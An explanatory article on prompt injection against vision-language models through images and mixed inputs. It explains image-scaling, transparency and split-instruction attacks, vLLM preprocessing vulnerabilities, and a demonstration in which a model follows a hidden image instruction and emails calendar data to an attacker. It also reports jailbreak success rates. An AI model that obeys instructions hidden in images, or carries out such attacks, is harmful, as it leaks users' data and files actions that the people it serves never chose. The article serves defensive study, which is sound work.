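# Security of multimodal AI systems against prompt injection through images and mixed inputs

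## How multimodal applications read images, and what prompt injection is

A vision-language model takes images and text together as input and produces text or actions. Companies build these models into applications that describe photographs, extract numbers from scanned forms and operate websites from screenshots. Prompt injection is input that makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. The most familiar cases use text, such as a sentence hidden in a web page that a model summarises. Images can also carry prompt injections, because the model processes the image and the developer's instructions in one pass and has no built-in way to separate commands from material to examine.

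### From photograph to expense claim

An employee using an AI assistant to file expense claims might upload a photo of a restaurant receipt and type a short note about a client dinner. The developer has already written standing instructions, called the system prompt, for the model to find the merchant, date and total and then file the claim.

The upload crosses a trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. Although the employee has a login and a contract, the text on the receipt came from a restaurant's till, and the company knows nothing about who programmed the till.

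The next step is preprocessing, which is everything software does to an image between receiving it and giving it to the model. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, by a company team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, lists resizing, cutting into tiles and normalising the pixel values. Resizing can discard most of an image's pixels. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized their training images to 224 by 224, or about 50,000 pixels, whereas a phone photograph has several million. Products that must read small print keep more detail than that, but most still shrink the image somewhat, which can change what it shows.

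The picture then goes to the vision encoder, a neural network that divides the image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, or vector. These vectors are the image tokens. With the 14-by-14-pixel patches that Shukor and colleagues used, a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches. Similarly, software splits the system prompt and the employee's note into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each.

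Because the two sets of vectors come from different networks, a small trained layer called a projection converts the image tokens into the format of the text tokens. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, write the result as a single sequence, *e* = [*e*ᵥ ; *e*ₚ], with the image tokens first and the text tokens after them. The language model generates its output from that sequence one token at a time:

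P(y | xₚ, xᵥ) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, xₚ, xᵥ)

Here xₚ is the text prompt, xᵥ is the image and yᵢ is the *i*-th token of the output. The probability of each output token is conditioned on both the image and the prompt, so a change to either can change it.

For the receipt, the model may output an answer, such as the merchant and the amount. It may also output a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an action, in this case creating a claim in the finance system. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. The finance system receives only the finished request, so it has no record of whether the amount came from the receipt's total or from a sentence printed underneath.

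### Separate encoders, early fusion and OCR

In the traditional design, called late fusion, a separate encoder feeds a language model. The developer attaches a trained vision encoder to a trained language model and continues training the pair on images with text. Early fusion combines the two kinds of input from the start. Shukor and colleagues define it strictly as one transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that takes both text tokens and raw image patches. It has no vision encoder, only a linear layer that gives each patch the right length. They trained 457 models to compare architectures and training mixtures, and the two designs performed about equally, with early fusion slightly ahead among the smaller models.

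The term "early fusion" has since come to be used more loosely. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use it for training on images and text from the first step, and their models keep a ready-made vision encoder. NVIDIA likewise presents Meta's Llama 4 as an early-fusion model while describing an encoder in its pipeline. A security reviewer therefore can't tell from the label on a data sheet whether a model has a separate encoder. The early approach may well spread. In Liew and colleagues' experiments, the visual advantage of late fusion shrank as models grew, while the loss in text performance it caused stayed about the same, though their largest model had only 3.5 billion parameters.

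The choice between these designs has a limited effect on prompt injection because both deliver the receipt to the model as vectors in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

In an older arrangement, the application first runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into characters. An OCR-first receipt assistant passes the extracted text to a text-only model, which never receives the picture. This loses the layout, the logo and probably any untidy handwriting, but it gives the developer a transcript of exactly what the model will receive, which a filter can search and an auditor can read later. Prompt injection is still possible because the OCR software also transcribes any hostile text on the receipt.

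A vision-language model works without that transcript. A developer can run OCR alongside it as a check, but the check covers only text that the OCR software recognises, and an image can convey an instruction without text. NVIDIA's team gave models picture puzzles, rows of ordinary images whose names together spell out a programming command, and the models produced the corresponding code. An OCR filter would find no text in such a puzzle. NVIDIA published these results as video demonstrations without success rates, so they show that models can follow such instructions, but not how often they do.

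### Why a prompt is not a database query

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It traces the weakness to developers' habit of joining their instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

Direct prompt injection comes from the user, while indirect prompt injection comes through third-party content the model processes for the user, such as a web page, document or image. David C gives an example of indirect injection in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

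OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, distinguishes direct injection through the user's prompt from indirect injection through external sources such as websites and files. An uploaded receipt arguably fits both categories. The 2026 edition classifies injection by who supplied the content, according to a summary by Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing tools. Injection is direct if the content comes from the user or someone with the user's access, and indirect if it comes from an external source and the user neither wrote nor saw it. By that test, an employee who doctors a receipt commits direct injection, and a restaurant that prints a faint hostile line on a genuine receipt commits indirect injection, at least if the employee didn't notice the line. Injection does not have to be malicious. In one of OWASP's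 2025 scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch AI-written applications, and an applicant's model picks it up by accident.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back nearly thirty years. SQL is the language applications use to send commands to databases. A vulnerable application builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries solved this. The application sends the command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's values are filled in, so it treats them as values whatever they contain.

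A language model has no blanks reserved for data, as a database query can. David C writes that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, "only ever 'next token'". Developers can put labels around untrusted material, and model makers can train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions. Both make a successful injection less likely. But the model has only learned a tendency to follow such labels, and it processes them with the same machinery as the hostile text, whereas a database always treats whatever fills the blanks as data.

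The software knows exactly which positions in the sequence hold image tokens, but this doesn't let it separate data from instructions within an image, because the image has to influence the output. If an assistant is asked for the total on a receipt, no setting lets the total through while blocking an injected instruction printed beneath it.

David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, and prefers to compare it to the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority on that party's behalf. The restaurant has no permission to file claims in the finance system, so it needs the receipt assistant, which does, to file them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", which would leave developers to reduce the likelihood of a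 successful attack and the damage it could do. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) offers much the same diagnosis, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP now tells designers to assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail.

### Instructions in a picture, and instructions split between picture and text

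In visual prompt injection, an image carries the instruction. The instruction may appear in plain print, in a picture puzzle, or in lettering that people overlook. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this last method on ordinary photographs in *Image-based Prompt Injection*. An image can also carry the instruction through an adversarial perturbation, a set of small pixel changes, computed by optimisation, that alter a model's output while a person sees little or no difference.

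Mixed-input injection depends on the model reading an image and text together. For example, a supplier emails a receipt with a covering message, and the application gives both to the model. The image contains part of an instruction and the message contains the rest. Filters that check images and messages separately may miss the attack because neither input contains the full command. OWASP's 2025 entry describes a text-only version, in which a CV contains a hostile prompt split into pieces. The entry's "multimodal" scenario, in which an image with a hidden prompt accompanies harmless text, is visual injection because the text adds nothing to the attack.

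Sources define "cross-modal" differently. OWASP uses it broadly, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the new edition, explains it as instructions hidden in images, audio or video. Yang and colleagues define it much more narrowly, as an attack that changes only the image but alters the task the model takes the text to set. The employee's request to file a receipt would stay the same, but the model would do something else. Yang and colleagues use "multimodal" only for attacks that alter both inputs, where the altered text is what changes the task. Their cross-modal attack is a kind of visual injection, and their multimodal attack is close to mixed-input injection.

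Yang and colleagues also argue that earlier image-only attacks changed what a model perceived but not its task. That claim may be too broad, because Nagaraja and colleagues got a model to output the attacker's words instead of a description of the photograph. But they sent each picture without text, so the image had no written user request to override.

### Jailbreaks and misreadings

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to defeat a model's safety training, for example to get instructions it would normally refuse to give. Simon Willison (2024), the developer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using that term to mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters; maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*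 reproduces these definitions. OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to the vendor Pillar Security, MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does the same. Pillar Security warns that this grouping can obscure differences that matter when a team chooses its controls.

Willison's distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is more useful to someone building an application. For example, text on a receipt might instruct an assistant to inflate a claim. The instruction contains nothing dangerous, and filing claims is the assistant's job, so training against harmful content doesn't teach the model to refuse it. An image can also contain a jailbreak, but in that case the user supplies the image and wants the result.

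Ordinary misclassification involves no attacker. For example, a crease in the receipt may lead the model to read 31 as 81. An attacker can also cause such a misreading deliberately with an adversarial perturbation, and the company may lose as much money as it would to an injection. After a misreading, however, the model is still filing the receipt, though with incorrect information, whereas after an injection it is doing something the attacker chose. Yang and colleagues also distinguish altered perception from a redirected task, though they call both prompt injection.

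The parties change from case to case:

| Case | Attacker | User | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection: an employee adds a hidden line to a receipt | The employee | The same employee | The employer |
| Indirect visual injection: a restaurant prints a hostile line on a genuine receipt | Whoever controls the printing | An employee acting in good faith | The employer, and the employee whose name is on the claim |
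| Mixed-input injection: a supplier splits an instruction between a receipt and its covering message | The supplier | An employee who submits both | The employer, and the employee whose name is on the claim |
| Jailbreak: a user coaxes forbidden content out of the model | The user | The same person | The model's provider, and anyone the content helps to harm |
| Ordinary misclassification: the model misreads a creased receipt | Nobody | The employee | Whoever bears the cost of the error |

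Login controls are least effective against the restaurant, because the employee has a valid account and made a legitimate request, and the attacker has no account to block.

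## What software does to an image before the model sees it

In the receipt example, the employee's phone decodes the photo file, turns the image upright and fits it to the screen. The expense assistant's server does similar work with different software before the model receives the image. If the two programs produce different pictures from the same file, the model's version may contain text that the employee never saw when approving the photo. An attacker could therefore use preprocessing for prompt injection.

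Preprocessing code also has ordinary software flaws. For example, a malformed file can crash a server, or an image URL can make the server send requests into a company's private network. These flaws don't depend on a model following an instruction, and conventional remedies such as patching and network restrictions work on them.

A pipeline may include the following steps, though the order varies and few applications use them all:

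| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | A web address | The bytes of an image or video file |
| Decoding | A compressed file | A grid of pixel values, with metadata |
| Orientation | Pixels and a rotation tag | Pixels the right way up |
| Transparency and colour | Pixels in any of several formats | Pixels with red, green and blue values only |
| Downscaling | A large grid of pixels | A smaller grid |
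| Tiling | One grid | Several grids of a fixed size |
| Frame sampling | A video or animation | A few still images |
| OCR | An image | Characters |
| Caching | A processed image | A stored result, for use if the same image arrives again |

Many of the published flaws are in vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to run language models on their own servers. Anyone can inspect its code, and its maintainers publish advisories, so having many published flaws doesn't mean vLLM is less secure than closed products.

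### Fetching and decoding

An application can send a model server the address of an image instead of the image itself, and the server downloads the image. Anyone who can supply the address can choose where the server sends a request. The address might belong to a machine on the company's internal network that the server can reach but an outsider can't. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

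vLLM had this flaw from version 0.5.0 until its developers fixed it in 0.11.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. The software placed no adequate limit on which hosts an image address could name. An attacker could map the internal network from response times and error messages. In a cluster of servers, the attacker could also feed false load figures to a management service, which might then make the wrong scaling decisions or shut the system down. The entry rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. The fix is an option that lets an operator list the domains from which vLLM may fetch media.

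Enforcing that list took several attempts. Software has to work out which host an address refers to, and vLLM used one library to check the address and another to process it. The two could interpret the same address differently, so an address could pass the check and still lead to a forbidden host. *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records this problem in vLLM versions before 0.14.1. The fix had the same weakness because the new check and the program that made the request still used different parsers, according to *CVE-2026-25960* by the security vendor Averlon.

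A third bypass became public on 17 August 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026). The code that prepared images for one family of models didn't use the protected download routine. An attacker could read any file the vLLM process could read, according to *CVE-2026-73560* from NixOS, a Linux distribution. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.26.0.

None of these flaws is a prompt injection, since the attacker exploits the server's position in the network regardless of how the model interprets the picture. But as with hidden text in images, two programs interpret the same input differently, and the check covers only one interpretation.

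Decoding turns a compressed file, such as a JPEG or PNG, into a grid of pixel values. Image and video formats are complicated, and a mistake in a decoder can let data from the file overwrite other parts of memory. Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* reproduces an advisory about such a mistake. vLLM passed videos to the image library OpenCV, which included a copy of the video software FFmpeg that mishandled malformed JPEG2000 frames. An attacker could use such a frame to run commands on the server. vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 were vulnerable in their default configuration when serving a video model. A team that reviewed only vLLM's own code would not have found the mistake, because it was in FFmpeg.

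Decoding also determines how much memory an image needs. Once decoded, a 4,000-by-4,000-pixel image takes up 48 million bytes at one byte per colour value, however small the compressed file is. A server therefore has to check an image's dimensions, not just its file size, before decoding it.

A single-pixel image could crash an entire vLLM server running a model built on the Idefics3 vision design, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-143* (2026). The image produced an array of the wrong dimensions, which caused a fatal error. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.4 until the fix in 0.12.0.

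### Orientation and transparency

A phone held sideways often saves the photo unrotated and adds a tag to the file's EXIF metadata that records how far to rotate it. Photo viewers apply this tag, but vLLM did not in versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026). An employee could see an upright receipt while the model received it on its side. vLLM had a resizing function that could also rotate images, but the person who reported the flaw found that only tests called it. The most likely result is an ordinary misreading, and the entry describes no prompt injection that used rotation.

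Transparency creates a more serious mismatch. Besides red, green and blue, a pixel may have a fourth value called alpha, which runs from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A viewer blends the pixel with whatever background it uses:

displayed value = alpha × stored value + (1 − alpha) × background

On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a black pixel with an alpha of 0 on a white background displays as 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so a person sees white. If a program discards alpha before passing the image to the model, the model receives only the stored value, 0, which is black.

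Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, examined 80 open-source vision models and 20 cloud services and found that 98 of the 100 discarded alpha, the image's transparency data. They tested 6,500 manipulated images and report that every attack succeeded. In one example, ChatGPT-4 read a speed limit as 75 where people saw 20. The two systems that did not discard alpha, both Google products, blended the image onto a solid background. Bard used black, while most image viewers use white, so its input still differed from what people saw. It described an X-ray of a healthy hand as showing a dislocation.

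The method works only in grey areas of an image, because alpha changes the brightness of a pixel's three colours together, not the balance between them. This limit does little to protect an expense system, since most receipts are black print on white paper. Traces of the hidden picture may show through in Windows 10 Photos and Mac Preview, which display images on a grey background. Xia and Chen tested how well the images deceived people on only 20 college-age participants.

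Their tests measured whether systems recognised the wrong object, face or number, and none involved an instruction. But if a hidden "75" can reach a model, a hidden sentence presumably can too.

Xia and Chen also built a detector. It removes the alpha channel from an image, blends the original onto 256 shades of grey, and compares the brightness distributions of the results. It correctly sorted 1,000 manipulated and 1,000 ordinary images. Xia and Chen contacted Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and write that the replies indicated the companies were working on the problem. A simpler fix is to blend every image onto the background the user sees and give the model the result.

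vLLM already did something like this for images with a full alpha channel. However, PNG files can also store transparency in a separate block called tRNS, and vLLM sent those files through a simpler conversion that ignored it. Faint or invisible elements could then become solid in the model's copy. This was part of the same advisory as the rotation error, and OSV links to a merged fix. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026), last updated in June, still listed no solution. It classes the problem as an "Interpretation Conflict" and scores it 4.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-12491* describes the possible harm as a model misinterpreting an image. For an agent with access to email or a finance system, hidden text could matter more than that score suggests.

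In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems*, the US defence information centre CSIAC describes a scenario in which an attacker designs a transparency layer that causes an airport scanner to classify a weapon as a shoulder bag.

### How downscaling discards pixels

Large images take a lot of computation to process. A 4,000-by-4,000-pixel image divided into 14-by-14-pixel patches would give a model about 82,000 patches, compared with 256 for a 224-by-224 image. Most systems therefore shrink large images first. They derive each pixel of the smaller image from one or more pixels of the original, and the main methods differ in how many they use.

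For each output pixel, nearest-neighbour scaling copies the closest original pixel and ignores the rest. When it reduces a 4,000-by-4,000 image to 1,000 by 1,000, it keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 block. The other 15 million of the image's 16 million pixels don't affect what the model receives, though they make up most of what the person sees.

Bilinear scaling averages nearby pixels, usually from a 2-by-2 window, and gives closer pixels more weight. Bicubic scaling uses a 4-by-4 window and a smoother curve for the weights. Area scaling takes a plain average of every pixel in the block that the new pixel replaces.

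Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a formula for the largest share of the original pixels that a method can use. For a square image it is

r ≤ (σ / β)²

where σ is the width of the window in pixels and β is the old width of the image divided by the new one. A result above 1 means that the windows overlap and the method uses some pixels more than once. For two reductions the formula gives:

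| Method | Window | 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide | 8,000 to 1,000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 by 1 | 1 pixel in 16 | 1 pixel in 64 |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 by 2 | At most 1 in 4 | At most 1 in 16 |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 by 4 | Up to all, with unequal weights | At most 1 in 4 |
| Area | As wide as the reduction | All, with equal weights | All, with equal weights |

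The share falls with the square of the reduction, and anyone who uploads an image can increase the reduction by making the image larger.

Discarding pixels can produce patterns that weren't visible before, an effect called aliasing. Suppose an image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, which look grey from a normal distance. A program that keeps every fourth column will pick only black columns or only white ones, so the smaller image will be solid black or solid white. Under the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from signal processing, reconstructing a signal from samples requires a sampling rate of at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Stripes this fine have a high frequency, and one sample every four pixels is too few to capture them.

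Aliasing normally happens by accident and spoils photographs of brickwork or striped shirts. In an image-scaling attack, someone changes the pixels that the software will read when it shrinks an image, so that a chosen picture appears in the smaller version. Quiring and colleagues describe this as targeted aliasing. The smaller version must match the attacker's picture, and the full-size image must still look like the original to a person. Keeping the full-size image convincing is easiest when the pixels the software reads are few and far apart.

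The same scaling method can be safe in one library and unsafe in another. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three popular libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear and bicubic windows at a fixed size however large the reduction was. Pillow widened them in proportion to the reduction, so that they overlapped and covered the whole image. "Bicubic" scaling could therefore leave three quarters of an image unused in one library and use all of it in another. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, the default when a program called Pillow directly, was still a weak point because it read one pixel at a time. These findings apply to the versions current in 2020.

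### Scaling attacks on image classifiers

Xiao and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They used it to cause obvious misclassifications in cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services didn't reveal how they resized images.

Quiring and colleagues explained the cause a year later and measured both conditions of the attack. They hid a second photograph in each of 600 source images, then reduced the images to 224 by 224 pixels for a standard image classifier. When OpenCV or TensorFlow did the scaling, the classifier returned the hidden photograph's class every time. With Pillow's bilinear method, it did so in 87% of cases.

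The 36 people who examined samples of the manipulated images missed most of the hidden pictures in the OpenCV and TensorFlow images when the reduction was more than fivefold, but always noticed them in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. An attacker could still control what the classifier received through Pillow, but only by changing so many pixels that people could see the hidden picture.

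Quiring and colleagues proposed two remedies. A developer could switch to area scaling, which weights every pixel equally, but this blurs the image and can leave faint traces of the attack that confuse a classifier. Alternatively, software could find the pixels that the scaling method will read and replace each one with the median of its neighbours. An attacker would then need to alter about half the pixels around each point, and the researchers report that even attackers who knew about the defence couldn't do so without leaving strong visible marks. The computation needed for the median filter grows with the square of the factor by which the image is shrunk.

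*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) extends the threat to training data. It describes how an attacker could hide manipulated images from the people who check a dataset, because the manipulation appears only after scaling. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even a perfectly robust neural network would be vulnerable, because it would correctly classify the image that the attacker made appear after scaling.

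*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) argues that downscaling attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some preprocessing methods on popular platforms were vulnerable by default. In a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020), Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, noted that no one had yet reported a real attack. Fixes were available, but developers had to know about the problem to choose them. In 2020, an attack typically produced a wrong label. Vision-language models made the attacks more serious, since the hidden picture could now contain a sentence that the model might act on.

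### The calendar demonstration

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that this could happen in commercial products. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes successful injections against these systems:

- the Gemini CLI, Google's tool for using its Gemini models from a command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, running a Gemini model
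- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent product from another company

The firm's main demonstration used the Gemini CLI. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links online applications, through a server that lets the model use Zapier's functions as tools. When a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, the software shrank it, revealing an instruction that was not visible at full size. The model followed the instruction, and Zapier sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

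The demonstration relied on a setting as well as a hidden image. The default configuration for the Zapier server marked it as trusted, so the Gemini CLI approved every tool call without asking the user. This automatic approval allowed the instruction in the image to extract data. If the tool had asked first, the user could have noticed that a question about a picture had led to an email.

The interfaces made the mismatch harder to notice. The Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image it sent to the model. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original, which would have falsely reassured a careful user who looked at it.

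An attacker needs to know something about how the target scales images, because scaling methods require different manipulations and libraries implement the same method differently. An image made for one service may therefore fail on another. The researchers first had to work out what each product used, which they did by sending test images and studying the results, so keeping the method secret offers only limited protection. Trail of Bits demonstrated that the attack worked on these products but did not publish success rates, so its reliability is unclear.

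The firm recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling images. If software does transform an image, it should show users a preview of what the model will receive, including in command-line tools. The recommendation the firm considers strongest is that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's confirmation.

Trail of Bits advises against simply looking for the least vulnerable scaling method, because attacks aren't limited to the three methods it tested. This advice conflicts with the 2020 work's case for area scaling.

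Neither the firm's account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark. The researchers later presented the work at the Black Hat Europe security conference. The abstract of their talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio conversion and dithering (imitating missing colours with patterns of dots) among other preprocessing steps that could carry injections.

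### How well scaling attacks work on newer models

Zeeshan and Satti (2025) made the attack adaptive in *Chameleon*. Their program changes an image, sends it to the model, and uses the response to choose the next change. They report a much higher success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash than the 32.1% average for fixed images.

The paper's figures are weak evidence. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, but the results give 87% for one search method and 91% for the other. The abstract also reports that the attack reduced decision accuracy in multi-step tasks by over 45%, but the results contain no such measurement. The slower search averaged 31.7 rounds, each of which should require at least one query to the model, yet the paper reports 15.84 queries per trial. The tests used 20 images and one model, and nobody checked whether people noticed the changes.

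In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images of textured scenes, such as foliage and woven fabric, with an instruction worked into each. They asked four commercial models to describe every image and any text in it, once at 512 by 512 pixels and once after shrinking it. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model did not report the instruction at the larger size but did at the smaller one.

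Success depended heavily on how far the researchers reduced the image:

| Size after reduction | Average success across four models |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

Few products would shrink an upload to 64 by 64 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues describe that setting as a stress test. The attack mostly failed at the two larger sizes, which are closer to those in actual use and so are a better guide to the risk for a document-reading application, at least from this type of image. The study also defines "hidden" by the model's output at full size, so it doesn't establish that a person would miss the text.

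Area scaling did not help in a separate test on 100 images with a smaller model, where the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with area scaling. Median filtering, JPEG compression and blurring made no meaningful difference either. These results are consistent with Quiring and colleagues' work, because their defences deal with pictures hidden in a few sparse pixels. In Zhao and colleagues' images, the lettering seems to be part of the broad pattern of light and dark, and fine texture obscures it at full size. Averaging would remove the texture and leave the lettering, so a scaling method that gives every pixel equal weight may even make the words clearer. That supports Trail of Bits' warning against relying on the choice of scaling method.

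Comparing versions of the image worked better. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, reads an image at full size and in nine reduced copies, and rejects it if text appears consistently in the copies but not in the original. It cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attackers adapted their images to the detector once, it cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but that is a small sample. It also has to process ten versions of every upload.

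The researchers also placed their images on web pages and had agents use the pages. Agents running Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% in the baseline, but took an action relevant to the attack in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. Agents running GPT-4o took such an action in 3.67% of cases, up from 1.67%. If each percentage covers the full 300 cases, the increase in actions is five runs for Gemini-3-Flash and six for GPT-4o.

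### Tiles, video frames and OCR

Some systems cut a large image into tiles and process each one separately, so that the model can read small print that would be lost if the whole image were shrunk. Tiling doesn't always prevent downscaling, because a system that limits the number of tiles has to shrink any image that would exceed the limit. Some systems also add a reduced copy of the whole image to show the layout. To see what the model receives, a developer has to inspect the tiles and any reduced copy, because they may differ from the uploaded image.

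Video needs a similar selection over time. A one-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, and a system that samples one frame per second sends the model only 60 of them. A viewer can easily miss a frame shown for a thirtieth of a second, but if the sampler selects it, it becomes one of the 60 images the model receives.

vLLM loaded only the first frame of animated GIF and PNG files, according to OSV's entry on the rotation and transparency errors, so the model based its answer on that frame while a person would see the whole animation. A moderation service that ran its model on vLLM could have approved an animation whose later frames broke its rules.

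A filter that searches an OCR transcript can miss an instruction if the OCR software and the model process different versions of the image. In the calendar demonstration, the full-size image contained no visible instruction, so a filter run on the upload could have found nothing while the model received a readable instruction. The filter can also miss hidden transparent elements if the OCR program blends the image onto a background and the model's software does not. A developer who uses OCR as a check should run it on the image as the model receives it, after all other processing. ScaleGuard goes further by comparing transcripts of the image at several sizes.

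### Caching

Processing an image takes time, so a server may store the result and reuse it when the same image arrives again. The server recognises a repeat by its hash, a short value computed from the image's data. Two different images should have different hashes.

vLLM sometimes gave different images the same hash, so it could use a stored result for the wrong image. The software computed the hash from the raw pixel data and left out the image's width, height and colour mode, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) explains. An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 would have the same hash if their pixel values came in the same order, even though the rows break in different places and the pictures look different. GitLab lists data leakage among the possible consequences, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* warns that an attacker could poison the cache and cause unexpected output. The flaw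 affected versions from 0.7.0 until the developers corrected it in 0.9.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722*, the official record.

This is an ordinary programming error, but its effect resembles that of a scaling attack, because the model may answer about a picture the user didn't send. It would be hard to use against a particular employee's receipt, because the attacker would first have to get an image with the same sequence of pixel values as the employee's photo into the cache. A standard picture that many people upload, such as a blank form or a company logo, would be an easier target.

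## How instructions in images change what a model does

After preprocessing, an image can redirect the model through text a person could read, text that is hard to notice, or an adversarial perturbation with no readable text. An attacker can also combine an image with text, which is called mixed-input injection.

How well each route works depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with full access has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how a change to any pixel would affect the output. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. With a commercial model, an attacker can usually only send images through the public interface and read the replies. An attacker can also prepare an image on one model and use it against another, which researchers call a transfer attack.

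Text in images could mislead models before chatbots accepted pictures. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, labelled an apple as an iPod when they attached a handwritten "iPod" note to it. They called this a typographic attack. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected instructions through altered images and sounds. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes two versions of their attack, one that forces a chosen output and one that steers the model's behaviour for a whole conversation. The same year, Bailey and colleagues controlled models with "image hijacks", but they needed full access to the models.

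### Text that a person could read

The simplest method is to write text on the image. In one example from *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024), researchers added a false line about citizenship to a photo of a Japanese man. The model then got his nationality wrong and revealed details that a privacy rule should have protected.

Nagaraja and colleagues put bright, readable text on ordinary photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, now an old model. Across the 12 wordings they tried, the model output the attacker's words instead of describing the photo between 73% and 100% of the time. This was an easy test because the injected text didn't have to override a user request.

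Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, gave the model a competing task, summarising a web page. They tested eight commercial models, but only GPT-4o and Claude 3 accepted images. GPT-4o followed the injected instruction. Claude 3 acknowledged it but refused, which Yeo and Choi count as a partial success for the attack. The instruction asked how to make a weapon, so the refusal may reflect Claude's safety training more than any resistance to prompt injection. Yeo and Choi give no success rates for images and call their results indicative because they kept limited logs of early runs. They say image-based injection "proved highly effective", which is a strong conclusion to draw from two models.

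Some models are less likely to act on an instruction in a picture than on the same instruction in text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested 1,000 harmful requests in both forms. Typed requests got past GPT-4o's safety training 36% of the time, and pictures of them 8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 47% and 22%, while Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen model were about equally vulnerable to both. These are jailbreak results, so they don't show how often a picture would override an honest user's request.

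*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can make a model take a specific action by changing only an image. In each of the paper's 100 tasks, the image is a scanned document, and a user asks a specific question about it. The researchers ran the tasks in two scenarios. In one, the attack succeeds if the model reveals a particular private fact from its system prompt, which tells it to keep such facts secret. In the other, the attack succeeds if the model makes a tool call with the exact function and arguments the attacker chose, in a format that software would execute. A call with one wrong argument counts as a failure.

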